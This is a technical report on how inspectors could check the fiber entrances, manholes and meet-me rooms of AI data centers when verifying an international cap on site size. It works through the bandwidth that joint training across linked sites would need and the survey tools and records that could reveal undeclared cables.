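# On-Site Inspection of Fiber Entry Points and Meet-Me Rooms at AI Data Centers

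## Why inspectors would look at fiber, and how it enters an AI data center

On-site inspection of fiber is one possible way to check an agreement that limits the size of AI facilities. An AI data center is a building, or a campus of several, that houses the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Almost all the data that enters or leaves it travels as light through glass fiber. Inspectors who see where the fiber comes in, how many strands there are and what equipment sends light through them can begin to judge whether the site works alone or together with others. No international agreement of this kind is in force. Research on how states could check one is called AI verification. Researchers call the inspected party the prover and the inspecting party the verifier.

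A site cap may limit the computing power at one facility or its links with other facilities. A company could evade a cap on computing power alone by linking sites. Suppose the cap is 100,000 chips, and a company builds two sites of 90,000 chips each, several hundred miles apart, and joins them by fiber. Each site holds a copy of the same model and trains it on its own share of the data. Periodically, the sites exchange the corrections they have computed, called gradients, and apply the average to both copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this method as data parallel training. The company has trained one model on 180,000 chips, but inspectors counting chips at either site would find that site within the limit.

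Chip inspections as currently proposed would not catch the company either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes such an inspection in some detail, to be carried out by the US export-control agency or accredited auditors. Inspectors check serial numbers against those the company reported, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and report any discrepancies. These steps are meant to establish where restricted chips are, so the company could pass all of them while its two sites trained a model together.

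### Fairwater: two sites built to work together

Microsoft has openly built a pair of sites like this for commercial reasons. Its Fairwater data center near Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and connects to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. Microsoft's feature *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), that lets sites in different states train new models together. Each chip processes a slice of the training data and then shares its results with all the others, so a slow link anywhere leaves the other chips idle. Microsoft chose distant locations because of land and power. *Infinite scale*, a companion post, adds that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. Developers therefore have a motive to split training between sites even without a cap, and a cap would give them another.

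How closely the two sites work together is less clear. According to *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, a trade-press article from Data Center Frontier, pre-training (the first and most delay-sensitive phase) typically stays within one site, while later phases such as reinforcement learning can move to another. Microsoft's own feature describes a tighter arrangement, with a single job spread over many sites. Either arrangement would get around a cap on chips per site by putting more chips behind one model than the cap allows, but the two would place quite different loads on the fiber.

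Microsoft gives 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the whole network but no separate figure for the Wisconsin–Atlanta link. The feature describes some of the cable as new and some as acquired years ago and repurposed, whereas the Microsoft post counts "over 120,000 new fiber miles". The telecom industry normally counts fiber miles by the strand, so one mile of a 100-strand cable is 100 fiber miles. If Microsoft counts this way, its total would equal about 170 strands over a 700-mile route, though the total covers many routes. Neither Microsoft text gives a distance. The 700 miles is an estimate from Data Center Frontier, whose article carries a notice that AI helped write parts of it.

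Repurposed cable is harder for inspectors to detect than new cable. A new trench between two AI sites might show up in satellite pictures or construction permits. Repurposing cable that has been in the ground for a decade leaves no such signs, and only the equipment at its ends shows that its use has changed.

### From the street to the servers

A strand is one hair-thin glass fiber. Most long-distance links use a pair of strands, one for each direction, and a cable may hold hundreds of strands. AI verification papers describe only the part of the fiber route near its inner end, so the description of the outer part here is based on general telecom practice, and details vary by site.

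The cable follows a road or railway and reaches the property at a manhole, an underground chamber where pipes meet and crews can pull, coil or join cable. From there it runs through a buried pipe called a conduit, or duct. Digging costs far more than pipe, so builders tend to lay several conduits at once and leave some empty, which lets a crew add cable later without digging again. The conduit ends at a sealed opening in the building's wall or floor, which leads into the entrance room.

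Outdoor cable often contains materials that burn easily, and fire codes limit how far it may run indoors. In the entrance room, technicians splice its strands to those of an indoor cable, usually by melting the glass ends together. They might splice only 48 of a cable's 288 strands and leave the other 240 coiled in a tray, so a mismatch between the strand counts at the wall and further inside can be innocent.

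The indoor cable leads to the meet-me room, where each strand ends at a numbered port on a patch panel. Short removable cords join one port to another, and a longer cable between two parties' ports is called a cross-connect. The strand may be dark, meaning that no equipment sends light through it, until it is connected to an optical line terminal. (In home broadband, the same name refers to a different device.) The terminal combines many wavelength channels, each a separate color of laser light carrying its own data, and sends them down the strand together. The terminal connects to a router, which directs the traffic, and the router connects to the servers through switches and cables.

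*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes this last stretch. Traffic from outside passes through a wide-area router, which the paper treats as the physical boundary of the data center's network. A gateway then removes the encryption that protected the data in transit, and the internal network carries the data to the chips. This description is of chatbot traffic, with requests coming in and answers going out. Traffic for joint training may enter another way. Microsoft presents the AI WAN as an extension of the networks that connect the chips inside a site, and a strand that serves it might never touch the gateway that handles customers' requests. It is safer for an inspector to start at the outer wall and work inward, because one who starts at the main router and works outward could miss such a strand.

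The route also depends on who owns the building. In a colocation building, a landlord rents space and power to many tenants, and several carriers bring in cable to reach them. Carriers and tenants connect their networks in the meet-me room. The landlord runs this room and usually charges for each cross-connect, which creates a record that the prover did not write. But the prover's strands may share a panel with those of banks and broadcasters that have nothing to do with the agreement. Inspectors there would need managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

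A single-owner campus has fewer outsiders to protect, but also fewer outside records. The owner can run its own fiber directly to its own line terminals. If no carrier needs to connect to a tenant, the site may have a network room with patch panels instead of a conventional meet-me room, and the drawings and port lists all come from the prover. Fiber between two halls inside one fence counts as internal wiring if the cap applies to the campus, but as an inter-site link if the cap applies to each building.

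One excavator can cut a cable, so operators who need to avoid outages bring fiber in by two routes that share no trench and enter the building at different points, often into separate entrance rooms. Inspectors should expect at least two entrances. A declaration that lists only one is a reason to ask why, but it does not prove concealment, because AI sites do not always follow the usual rules on redundancy. In Atlanta, Microsoft omitted on-site generation and backup power systems for its AI chips because it judged the local grid reliable enough, although it describes the network backbone as highly resilient.

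### Completeness and capacity

Inspectors could examine fiber to test two claims: that no undeclared fiber leaves the site (completeness), and that the declared fiber carries no more than the agreement allows (capacity).

Capacity and completeness need separate treatment because they concern different parts of a cap on external links. Let *D* be the data rate over all declared strands, *U* the rate over any undeclared ones, and *L* the limit. The cap requires that *D* + *U* ≤ *L*. Capacity checks measure only *D*, however good the instruments are. Completeness is the claim that there are no undeclared strands, so *U* is zero. Without evidence for that claim, even an accurate measurement of *D* does little to show that the data center is within the cap.

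A verifier that is confident it has found every strand, but cannot measure the traffic, can work out an upper bound on that traffic from the number of strands and the equipment attached to them. The bound is valid, though it may be too loose to be useful. This is the main reason for an inspection to start with completeness, even though completeness is much harder to support than a claim about capacity. One overlooked cable makes it false, so inspectors have to search the whole boundary of the site, while a capacity check concerns only equipment whose location they already know. Completeness is a negative claim, that no other cable exists, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the general difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

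Inspectors would check manholes, conduits and entrance rooms mostly for completeness, and line terminals and routers for capacity. The patch panel matters for both, because the strands they count connect there to the equipment that lights them.

Both claims also depend on how the agreement words them. If the prover declares cables rather than strands, it can truthfully list one cable of 288 strands, eight of them lit, and light the rest later without adding to the list. "Carries" might refer to what the installed equipment could send or to what it did send over some period. This distinction matters if the permitted flow varies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a strict limit on data flow might loosen periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours, so that operators can load large models. Under such a rule, a reading taken on one afternoon would be weak evidence of how much data the fiber carries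 at other times.

Neither claim covers where a strand ends. Fairwater's network also connects to older supercomputers and the rest of Microsoft's cloud, so a lit fiber pair leaving Atlanta may serve another AI site, ordinary customers or both. An agreement could count all outbound capacity together. Inspectors would then not have to trace each strand, but sites with heavy ordinary traffic would be penalized. If the agreement counted only links between AI facilities, the verifier would need access to the far end of each link or records it can trust.

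### What the verification proposals say about external links

Limits on links between sites have been discussed since at least 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists data centers that exceed a "networking limit" among the violations that an agreement might need to detect. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

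Under that definition, the two sites in the opening example would be one cluster, whatever the distance between them. Almost any two AI data centers with a direct link would meet the bandwidth threshold, since Cankaya and colleagues give 100 gigabits per second, four times the threshold, as typical for a single link at the edge of a data center. The draft uses the definition to decide which chips need monitoring and does not cap the size of a site. The same test would cause more trouble in a site cap, because it would treat most of the industry as one facility.

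The proposals describe inspections in less detail than the rules. Wasil and colleagues list seven things to examine at a data center, including chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power and signs of hardware tampering. They present the list as open-ended, but no item on it concerns the cables that leave the building. Scher and colleagues would require each state to register its clusters every 90 days, including the chips' "associated interconnects," but they do not specify whether that phrase covers long-distance fiber. Their article on monitoring allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of network activity and restrictions on bandwidth. It does not explain how an inspector would establish which cables the network has.

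*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The rating covers data centers, chip factories and storage sites in general, so it does not establish whether inspectors can find a hidden cable.

Researchers have paid more attention to limiting how much data known links can carry than to showing that no other links exist. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the data that can flow in and out of small groups of chips (128 in their worked example). They think inspections and security cameras could check these limits without much difficulty. They are less sure about showing that the chips communicate only through the restricted channel and that no secret communication devices are present, though they expect a solution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,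 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes network taps, which copy or measure the traffic on a link, as one of six layers of verification.

Cankaya and colleagues are the most explicit about the assumptions behind a tap. Their design records a fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data center, so that the verifier can later challenge the prover to account for it. They assume that the facility is physically monitored and that all traffic has to pass through the tapped point. They leave the monitoring out of scope, and the protection they aim for applies to "the tapped wires". An untapped wire would defeat that protection, so an inspection of fiber entrances would have to rule one out.

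Baker and colleagues separate accounting for the use of known data centers from showing that nobody has hidden ones. Three of their six verification layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These sources could also help inspectors find an undeclared cable, because somebody has to pull and splice it. A contractor who remembers a night job at the north wall may be more useful to the verifier than another day of looking at panels.

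There is also a case against giving fiber so much weight. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because they expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one. If the verifier knows where all the chips are and what each one is doing, joint training should show up in the record of their use, and the cables matter less. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that training across distant sites will lose very little efficiency, and conclude that rules must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Inspectors would then have many more entrances to check, and training methods that need little communication would make any capacity limit harder to set. The case for fiber inspection is strongest under a more modest agreement that caps sites but doesn't let the verifier see what the chips compute.

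There seems to be no published procedure for inspecting the fiber entrances of an AI data center. Telecom engineers know how to find, count and test fiber, and arms inspectors have long experience with sites whose owners want to keep secrets. Any procedure that combines these skills is inferred from the two fields, and nobody appears to have tried one against a prover determined to hide a cable.

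## How much one fiber carries, and how much joint training needs

The usefulness of a strand count as an upper bound on a site's traffic depends on how much a strand can carry and how much data two sites must exchange to train one model. Engineers rate fiber in bits per second, while AI developers measure models in bytes. One byte is eight bits.

### The capacity of a fiber pair

The most data that a cable can carry in each direction, *C*, is

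*C* = *P* × *W* × *R*

where *P* is the number of fiber pairs, *W* the number of wavelength channels on each pair, and *R* the data rate of one channel.

*W* is the width of the usable band of light divided by the spacing between channels. Long-distance equipment commonly uses the extended C-band, a band of infrared light about 4.8 terahertz (THz) wide. With a channel every 75 gigahertz (GHz), the band has room for 64 channels. Links between data centers commonly run at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per channel, so one pair carries 64 × 400 Gb/s, or 25.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), in each direction.

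These are typical values from telecom engineering, and a real link may differ. Newer equipment offers 800 Gb/s channels, but each takes up about twice as much of the band, so the fiber's total capacity hardly changes. Equipment that also uses the neighboring L-band roughly doubles that total. On routes of many hundreds of miles, the operator may have to run slower channels or space them more widely because of amplifier noise.

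Cables sold to data center operators commonly hold between 288 and 6,912 strands. With the same equipment on every pair, the smallest of these would carry about 3,700 Tb/s and the largest about 88,000 Tb/s. Operators rarely light more than a fraction of the strands, because fiber costs little compared with the trench and the equipment at each end.

### What two sites have to send each other

Suppose that two sites train one model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The gradient that each site computes holds one correction for every parameter. At two bytes per correction, it comes to 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 terabits. The average data rate in each direction, *B*, is

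*B* = *N* × *b* / (*H* × *T*)

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the bits per correction, *H* the number of training steps between exchanges, and *T* the length of a step in seconds. In conventional training the sites exchange gradients after every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, they need 16 Tb / 10 s = 1.6 Tb/s. That is four of the 64 channels on one pair. If they exchange only once every 100 steps, they need 16 Gb/s, which is 4 percent of a single channel.

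The calculation assumes that each site sends one complete, uncompressed copy of its corrections and receives one, that the transfer is spread evenly over the time available, and that the chips keep computing during it. It ignores the small overhead of network protocols. More sites would raise the load somewhat. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) gives the multiplier for a ring, a common arrangement in which each site passes data to the next, as 2(*n* − 1)/*n* for *n* data centers. The multiplier is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight.

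Scher and Thiergart's estimate for a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is in the same range. The model has 405 billion parameters, and each training step takes about 6.2 seconds. They estimate that conventional training between separate groups of chips would need 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s), or about 1.05 Tb/s, in each direction.

The assumption of continuous computing makes little difference. If both sites stopped work during every exchange, a fully equipped fiber pair would still move the 16 terabits in about 0.6 seconds, adding about 6 percent to a 10-second step. Light takes only about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through glass. A company that owns a network like the one behind Microsoft's Fairwater sites therefore has enough fiber to train across them in the conventional way. Methods that exchange less data matter most to a company that has a low-capacity or borrowed link,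 or that wants its traffic to be inconspicuous.

### Training methods that exchange data rarely

The best-known of these methods is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google researchers proposed in 2023. All sites start from the same parameters, θ₀. Each site *m* then trains alone for *H* steps on its own data and arrives at slightly different parameters, θₘ. It computes the difference, Δₘ = θ₀ − θₘ, and the sites average their differences. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses this average in place of a gradient to update θ₀. The outer optimizer has momentum, meaning that part of each update carries over into the next. Every site copies the new parameters and starts again.

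The difference Δₘ contains as much data as an ordinary gradient, so plain DiLoCo reduces traffic only by sending it less often. It does not reduce the peak load, because all the data must be sent at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them in turn while the chips continue computing.

Decoupled DiLoCo, the April 2026 version, also lets sites train at different speeds. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever sites are ready and sends back the merged result. In their experiments, Douillard, Rush and colleagues used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was due at every step. At that interval, the trillion-parameter example would need about 67 Gb/s.

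Compressing the corrections lowers the required bandwidth further. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, the same team reduced each correction from 16 bits to four, and the model's error on held-out text rose by only 0.09 percent. At two bits it rose by 32 percent, which they considered unacceptable. Four-bit corrections would reduce the 67 Gb/s to 17 Gb/s, or to 4 Gb/s with an exchange every 100 steps.

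Others have gone further by combining several kinds of compression. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants jointly trained over ordinary internet connections, each contributing groups of eight Nvidia B200 chips. They shrank their corrections by a factor of more than 146. Their method used two-bit numbers and a buffer that records what compression leaves out so that later messages can make up for it. If the same compression worked at a trillion parameters with an exchange every 100 steps, the link would need about 110 megabits per second (Mb/s), which many office connections can provide.

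The traffic an inspector sees changes in pattern as well as volume. Plain DiLoCo would send a large burst every few minutes or hours and nothing in between. The streaming versions would probably produce a low, steady flow that is harder to distinguish from other traffic.

### The cost in model quality, and the scale reached so far

The evidence suggests that infrequent exchanges between two sites make a model only slightly worse, and that the penalty shrinks as models grow. If the penalty were large, a site cap would still limit linked sites to some extent. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of seven sizes with both conventional training and DiLoCo, which exchanged data every 30 steps, and compared their loss, a measure of prediction error. With two copies of the model, DiLoCo's loss was 0.7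 percent higher than that of conventional training at 35 million parameters and 0.1 percent lower at 2.4 billion. With eight copies, the penalty fell from 3.9 to 1.1 percent over the same range. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo did better than conventional training, as their formulas had predicted.

Even the 1.1 percent penalty is small compared with the improvement from extra computing power. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took more than three times the computation and lowered the loss by about 5 percent. A company that could train one model on nearly twice the permitted number of chips would have good reason to accept the penalty.

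Longer intervals between exchanges make the trained model worse, at least in small models. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports results as perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. With two workers, perplexity was 34.13 when they exchanged at every step, 35.35 when they exchanged every 128 steps and 36.37 when they exchanged every 512. With four workers, however, exchanging every 128 steps did slightly better than exchanging at every step, so differences of this size may partly be noise.

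Google's later results are closer to the situation inspectors would face. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on the April 2026 work, Douillard (2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. He notes that existing internet connections between data centers can supply this much without new infrastructure. Training ran more than 20 times faster than with conventional exchanges, but according to the paper, the conventional method had only the minimum bandwidth available, which makes the comparison somewhat contrived. Still, a link with roughly 1 percent of the capacity of one 400 Gb/s channel was enough for a real run.

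The post also gives a simulated comparison for eight data centers, in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s. In separate experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 percent with the new method and 64.4 percent with the old. Results were more mixed after further training. In the paper's comparison of 5-billion-parameter models given the same additional training, the DiLoCo model scored lower on a general knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8). The paper also cites a contrary result from Acker and colleagues, whose variant of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training from the start.

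None of this work reaches a trillion parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for models above 100 billion parameters and claims the largest model trained on a decentralized cluster at the time. The trillion-parameter figures here extrapolate by a factor of about ten from the largest of these models, and by more from the models used in careful comparisons of quality. The trend with size favors the company that wants to link its sites, but it doesn't prove that the methods work as well at the frontier.

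*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of these methods, notes that they also tolerate rounds in which only some participants can exchange results, and that participants can train on quite different kinds of data. The prover might therefore be able to suspend the exchange during an inspector's visit, and two sites would not need to share a data set. After a long break, one site would need a fresh copy of the parameters and the optimizer's state. Together these are about three times the size of the parameters alone, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues. In the trillion-parameter example that is 6 TB, which a single 400 Gb/s channel could deliver in two minutes.

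### The July 2026 experiment on interconnect limits

Scher and Thiergart's proposed interconnect limit would restrict the data flow between small groups of chips, so that each group could answer customers' requests but not join large training runs. They estimated that a group of 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B would receive at most 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s) of text, about 1.5 million times less than the gradient traffic in conventional training. To leave a margin for distributed methods, they assumed that developers could exchange data 100 times less often and make each exchange 100 times smaller, and suggested a limit of 1 Mb/s.

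Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried the idea on hardware, under Scher's supervision. They used two nodes (servers) with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, and measured the traffic between the nodes under different kinds of work:

| Work on the two nodes | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Conventional training (models of 8 and 3.7 billion parameters) | about 1 to 3 GB/s on average |
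| Answering text requests | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps | near zero, with spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second (MB/s) |

DiLoCo cut the total volume from over 10 TB to about 100 gigabytes (GB), but its spikes were still far higher than any from text or image generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s between nodes, eight times the earlier suggestion. The corrections for an 8-billion-parameter model total about 16 GB at two bytes each, so a single exchange would take more than four hours under that limit.

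The paper acknowledges that the test falls far short of a working system. The monitoring software ran on the prover's own machines, and the paper calls this version "trivially spoofable". It took a reading every 15 seconds, so a prover could send short bursts between readings, although a second alarm goes off when more than 2 GB passes in an hour. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit even when the site is complying. The test also used only four chips, which poorly represent a production cluster, and it left out reinforcement learning, in which chips spend most of their time generating text and little of it exchanging gradients.

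They tested only basic DiLoCo. With four-bit corrections and the transfer spread evenly over 500 steps of 10 seconds, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 0.8 MB/s, which is under the proposed limit but would set off the hourly alarm. Under the same assumptions, a trillion-parameter model would need 100 MB/s, or 100 times the limit. This kind of interconnect limit therefore looks sound for very large models but doubtful for small ones.

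### From a small group of chips to the edge of a site

The same kind of limit is difficult to apply at the fiber entrance because ordinary traffic grows with the number of chips, while joint training traffic does not. A limit there would otherwise be convenient, since a site has a few links at the entrance instead of thousands.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second as an upper figure for the output of one chip. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips sends about 1.4 MB/s. To help train the trillion-parameter model in the conventional way, the same group would have to send 200 GB/s, about 140,000 times as much, so no honest operator could mistake one kind of traffic for the other.

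A site with 1,000 such groups, or 72,000 chips, produces 1.44 GB/s of text, which is about 11.5 Gb/s. The link between the sites still carries 1.6 Tb/s of gradients, because the groups can average their gradients inside the building and send one combined copy to the other site. Joint training therefore needs about 140 times as much bandwidth as the text output, down from 140,000 times for a single group. Exchanging gradients only every 100 steps reduces the ratio to 1.4. With four-bit corrections as well, joint training would need less bandwidth than serving the site's customers.

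Real output takes more than two bytes per token because services commonly wrap each token in a formatted message as they stream it to the customer. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya allows 250 bytes for the whole message and estimates the traffic at the edge of a data center from throughput figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A unit of 256 chips then sends about 0.77 Gb/s, and a site with 200,000 chips sends about 600 Gb/s. At the same rate, 72,000 chips would send about 217 Gb/s.

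| Traffic in each direction at a site of 72,000 chips | Average rate | Share of one fiber pair |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, exchange at every step | 1.6 Tb/s | 6.3% |
| Customer output at 250 bytes per token | about 217 Gb/s | 0.8% |
| Joint training, exchange every 100 steps | 16 Gb/s | 0.06% |
| Customer output at 2 bytes per token | 11.5 Gb/s | 0.05% |
| Joint training, every 100 steps with four-bit corrections | 4 Gb/s | 0.02% |

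A limit on total traffic at the site's edge would therefore have to be so low to stop a patient prover that it would cut off most of the customers. A limit of 300 Gb/s, for example, would leave room for the customers and rule out conventional joint training, but would allow both of the slower forms in the table. Even the 25 Gb/s bandwidth threshold in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues is above the 16 Gb/s exchange, so the treaty would have to rely on its separate test of whether chips are networked to work together.

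A low traffic limit would be workable at a site that declares only training, with exceptions for loading data and moving finished models, because the site has no customers whose traffic could hide an exchange. The direction of traffic may also help reveal joint training, since chatbot output flows mostly outward to many destinations, whereas two sites that train together send each other roughly equal amounts. An agreement could therefore set rules for each link instead of for the site's whole network edge, and forbid or tightly limit any link to another AI site.

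### What a strand count can show

A single fiber pair, the smallest link that an agreement could permit, has 16 times the capacity that the most demanding form of joint training in the table needs and 6,400 times what the least demanding one needs. Even if distance or old equipment reduced the pair to a quarter of its nominal capacity, it could carry four times the traffic of conventional training. A cap on the number of strands therefore cannot keep bandwidth below what joint training needs.

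Inspectors should count individual strands, because one may be enough. Cankaya notes that equipment for sending data both ways over a single fiber has existed for some time, and Google uses a version of it inside its clusters of AI chips. An inspector who finds 287 strands on a panel and 288 in the cable should not dismiss the unaccounted-for strand as useless because it has no pair.

Counting strands can still reveal an undeclared link. If the declaration lists eight strands leading out of the building and the inspector finds ten, the prover needs to explain the other two, however little data they might carry. For this purpose, the count has to be almost exact. An inspector who misses 1 percent of the chips at a site has missed about 1 percent of its computing power, but one who misses two strands out of 288 may have missed the only link the prover wanted to hide, and that link would serve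 for joint training as well as the other 286 strands together.

A surplus of lit strands is weaker evidence, but it can justify further questions. Cankaya considers the possibility that real traffic at the edge of a 200,000-chip site is 100 times his estimate, or 60 Tb/s, which three pairs could carry. A site of this size with 40 lit pairs would have far more capacity than its customers seem to need. The operator might have good reasons, such as spare routes, older equipment with fewer channels, or capacity leased to others. To judge those reasons, inspectors would need to know what equipment is attached to each pair and where the pair's far end is.

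## Checking manholes, conduits and building entrances

Before inspectors can count strands, they need an entrance survey that lists every place where a cable could cross the site's boundary. The sequence below is inferred from ordinary telecom survey practice and the methods of nuclear inspectors.

### The declared drawings

The prover first hands over drawings of every duct bank, manhole and wall penetration. A duct bank is a group of conduits laid in one trench, often inside a block of concrete. A penetration is any opening that lets a pipe or cable through an outer wall, floor or roof. The drawings should show the site as the contractors built it, because crews often move a duct to avoid a rock or an old pipe, and the original design won't show the change. The drawings also need to give each duct's number, diameter, end points and contents.

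The declaration helps inspectors even if a dishonest prover leaves a duct off the drawings. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that mandatory self-reporting forces a deceptive state to tell much more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove, and sometimes leads it to contradict itself. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. At a data center, inspectors could compare the drawings with building permits and contractors' invoices. If the invoices cover 24 ducts and the drawings show 20, inspectors could ask the prover to account for the other four.

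### From the boundary to the wall

The inspectors then walk the boundary with the drawings. The boundary is the campus fence or the outer shell of each hall, depending on how the agreement defines a site. The inspectors look for manhole covers, smaller access boxes, cable marker posts, patched pavement and overhead lines. Carriers or the city may own some of the manholes, so the prover may not be able to open all of them.

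Opening a manhole is slow work because the crew has to test the air for gas and often pump out water before anyone climbs in. Inside, the ducts end as rows of round openings in the walls. Inspectors photograph each wall and record every duct as empty, occupied or plugged. A plug shows only that someone closed the opening, so the inspectors should ask the crew to remove it and look behind it.

Inspectors can check their duct counts by comparing neighboring manholes. If twelve ducts leave one manhole toward the next and only eleven arrive, one duct ends or turns off in between. Inspectors can track cables the same way, because a cable that enters a manhole must leave it, lie coiled inside it or end in a splice closure, a sealed case that holds the joints between cables. A cable's strands can leave a closure in several directions, so inspectors should note where each closure is and how many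 cables enter it.

Next, inspectors read the cable jackets. Manufacturers print text at short intervals along outdoor cable, usually giving the maker, date of manufacture, cable type, number of strands and a running length in feet or meters. The length marks let inspectors measure cable they can't see. Suppose a cable reads 10,400 feet where it leaves the last manhole and 10,950 feet where it enters the building, a difference of 550 feet. If the drawings show a 500-foot duct and a 50-foot coil, they match the readings. If they show a 200-foot duct and no coil, the cable took another route, the drawings omit a coil, or the two ends belong to different cables. The marks are typically accurate to about 1 percent, so inspectors can ignore a discrepancy of a few feet over this distance.

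The print on the cable gives the number of strands the maker put in it, which may differ from the number in use, and wear can make the print illegible. The prover also controls the cable. Inspectors should therefore treat the printed number as a claim to compare with the number of strands they later count at the patch panel.

Inspectors finish by matching each cable to the opening where it comes through the wall. In the entrance room, they list every opening and what comes through it, then compare that list with their record from the last manhole. Every cable running toward the building should come out of a listed opening with the same jacket text and a plausible length mark, and inspectors should be able to trace everything in the entrance room back to a manhole they have opened.

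### The register of penetrations

The survey produces a register with one line for each opening. These entries are invented, but they show the level of detail that inspectors would need:

| Opening | Declared use | Found on the first visit | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| North wall 4 | Telecom | Three inner tubes, one with a 288-strand cable, two empty | Manhole 2, duct 7 |
| North wall 5 | Spare | Empty, plugged at both ends | Manhole 2, duct 8 |
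| East wall 11 | Power | Three power cables, one 12-strand cable for grid control | Substation |
| Roof 2 | Radio | One dish, facing southwest | Declared tower |

On later visits, inspectors look for differences from the register, such as a new opening, a missing plug or a cable in a previously empty duct. Seals on the plugs and manhole covers could help show whether anyone has opened them between visits.

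The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a tool for this kind of comparison. In *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, Jung, Lebrun and colleagues describe a laser scanner that builds a three-dimensional model of a room in a few minutes, accurate to the millimeter. Inspectors scan the room again on a later visit, and software marks every object that has moved farther than a distance they choose. They don't have to put the scanner in the same place or use the same model of scanner. In an entrance room, such a scan would show a new pipe through the wall, but it would miss an extra cable inside an existing duct because it records only surfaces.

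### What the search tools can find

The walk and the manhole checks reveal visible openings, but inspectors would need other tools to look inside ducts and search for buried ones. In this table, the camera and locator reaches are typical of commercial equipment, and the radar figures come from Jung and colleagues.

| Tool | Typical reach | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duct camera | 200 to 500 feet along the duct | Cables, inner tubes, branches and blockages | Ducts with no known opening, and the contents of closed inner tubes |
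| Electromagnetic locator | 15 to 20 feet deep | Tracer wire, metal-armored cable, power cable | Ducts and cables without metal |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Under 3 feet in some wet clay, up to about 50 feet in dry ground | Metal objects, larger plastic pipes | Some plastic pipes, and objects that resemble the soil |

A duct camera sits on the end of a flexible rod that a technician pushes through the duct. It works best in an empty duct, because cables leave little room for it. If the rod is shorter than the distance between manholes, the technician has to push it in from both ends.

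A standard telecom duct is about 4 inches wide, and builders often pull several smaller tubes through it. Each tube can hold its own cable, and a cable about a third of an inch thick can contain 288 strands. Inspectors should therefore list each tube separately instead of marking the whole duct "occupied." Tubes often pass through a manhole without a break, so inspectors may have to go to the next place where a tube ends to see whether it holds anything.

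An electromagnetic locator detects the magnetic field around a current in buried metal. A technician usually connects a transmitter to a cable's metal armor, or to a tracer wire that the builders laid beside the duct, and follows the signal from above with a receiver. Some receivers can also detect live power cables without a transmitter. Many fiber cables contain no metal, because glass doesn't need it and metal can carry lightning or stray current into a building. A locator cannot detect these cables unless there is a tracer wire. If inspectors can reach one end of the duct, they can push a small transmitter through it and follow that instead, but this method won't reveal ducts they don't already know about.

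Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the ground and records the echoes from any boundary between materials with different electrical properties, so it doesn't depend on metal. Water weakens the pulses quickly. *Cleareye In-Ground and In-Concrete DIV Inspections* (Braatz, Jones and colleagues, 2012) reports that in dry, sandy soil from Arizona, a 100-megahertz signal falls to 37 percent of its surface strength at about 50 feet. If the same soil contains 5 percent water, the signal falls to that level at only 7 feet.

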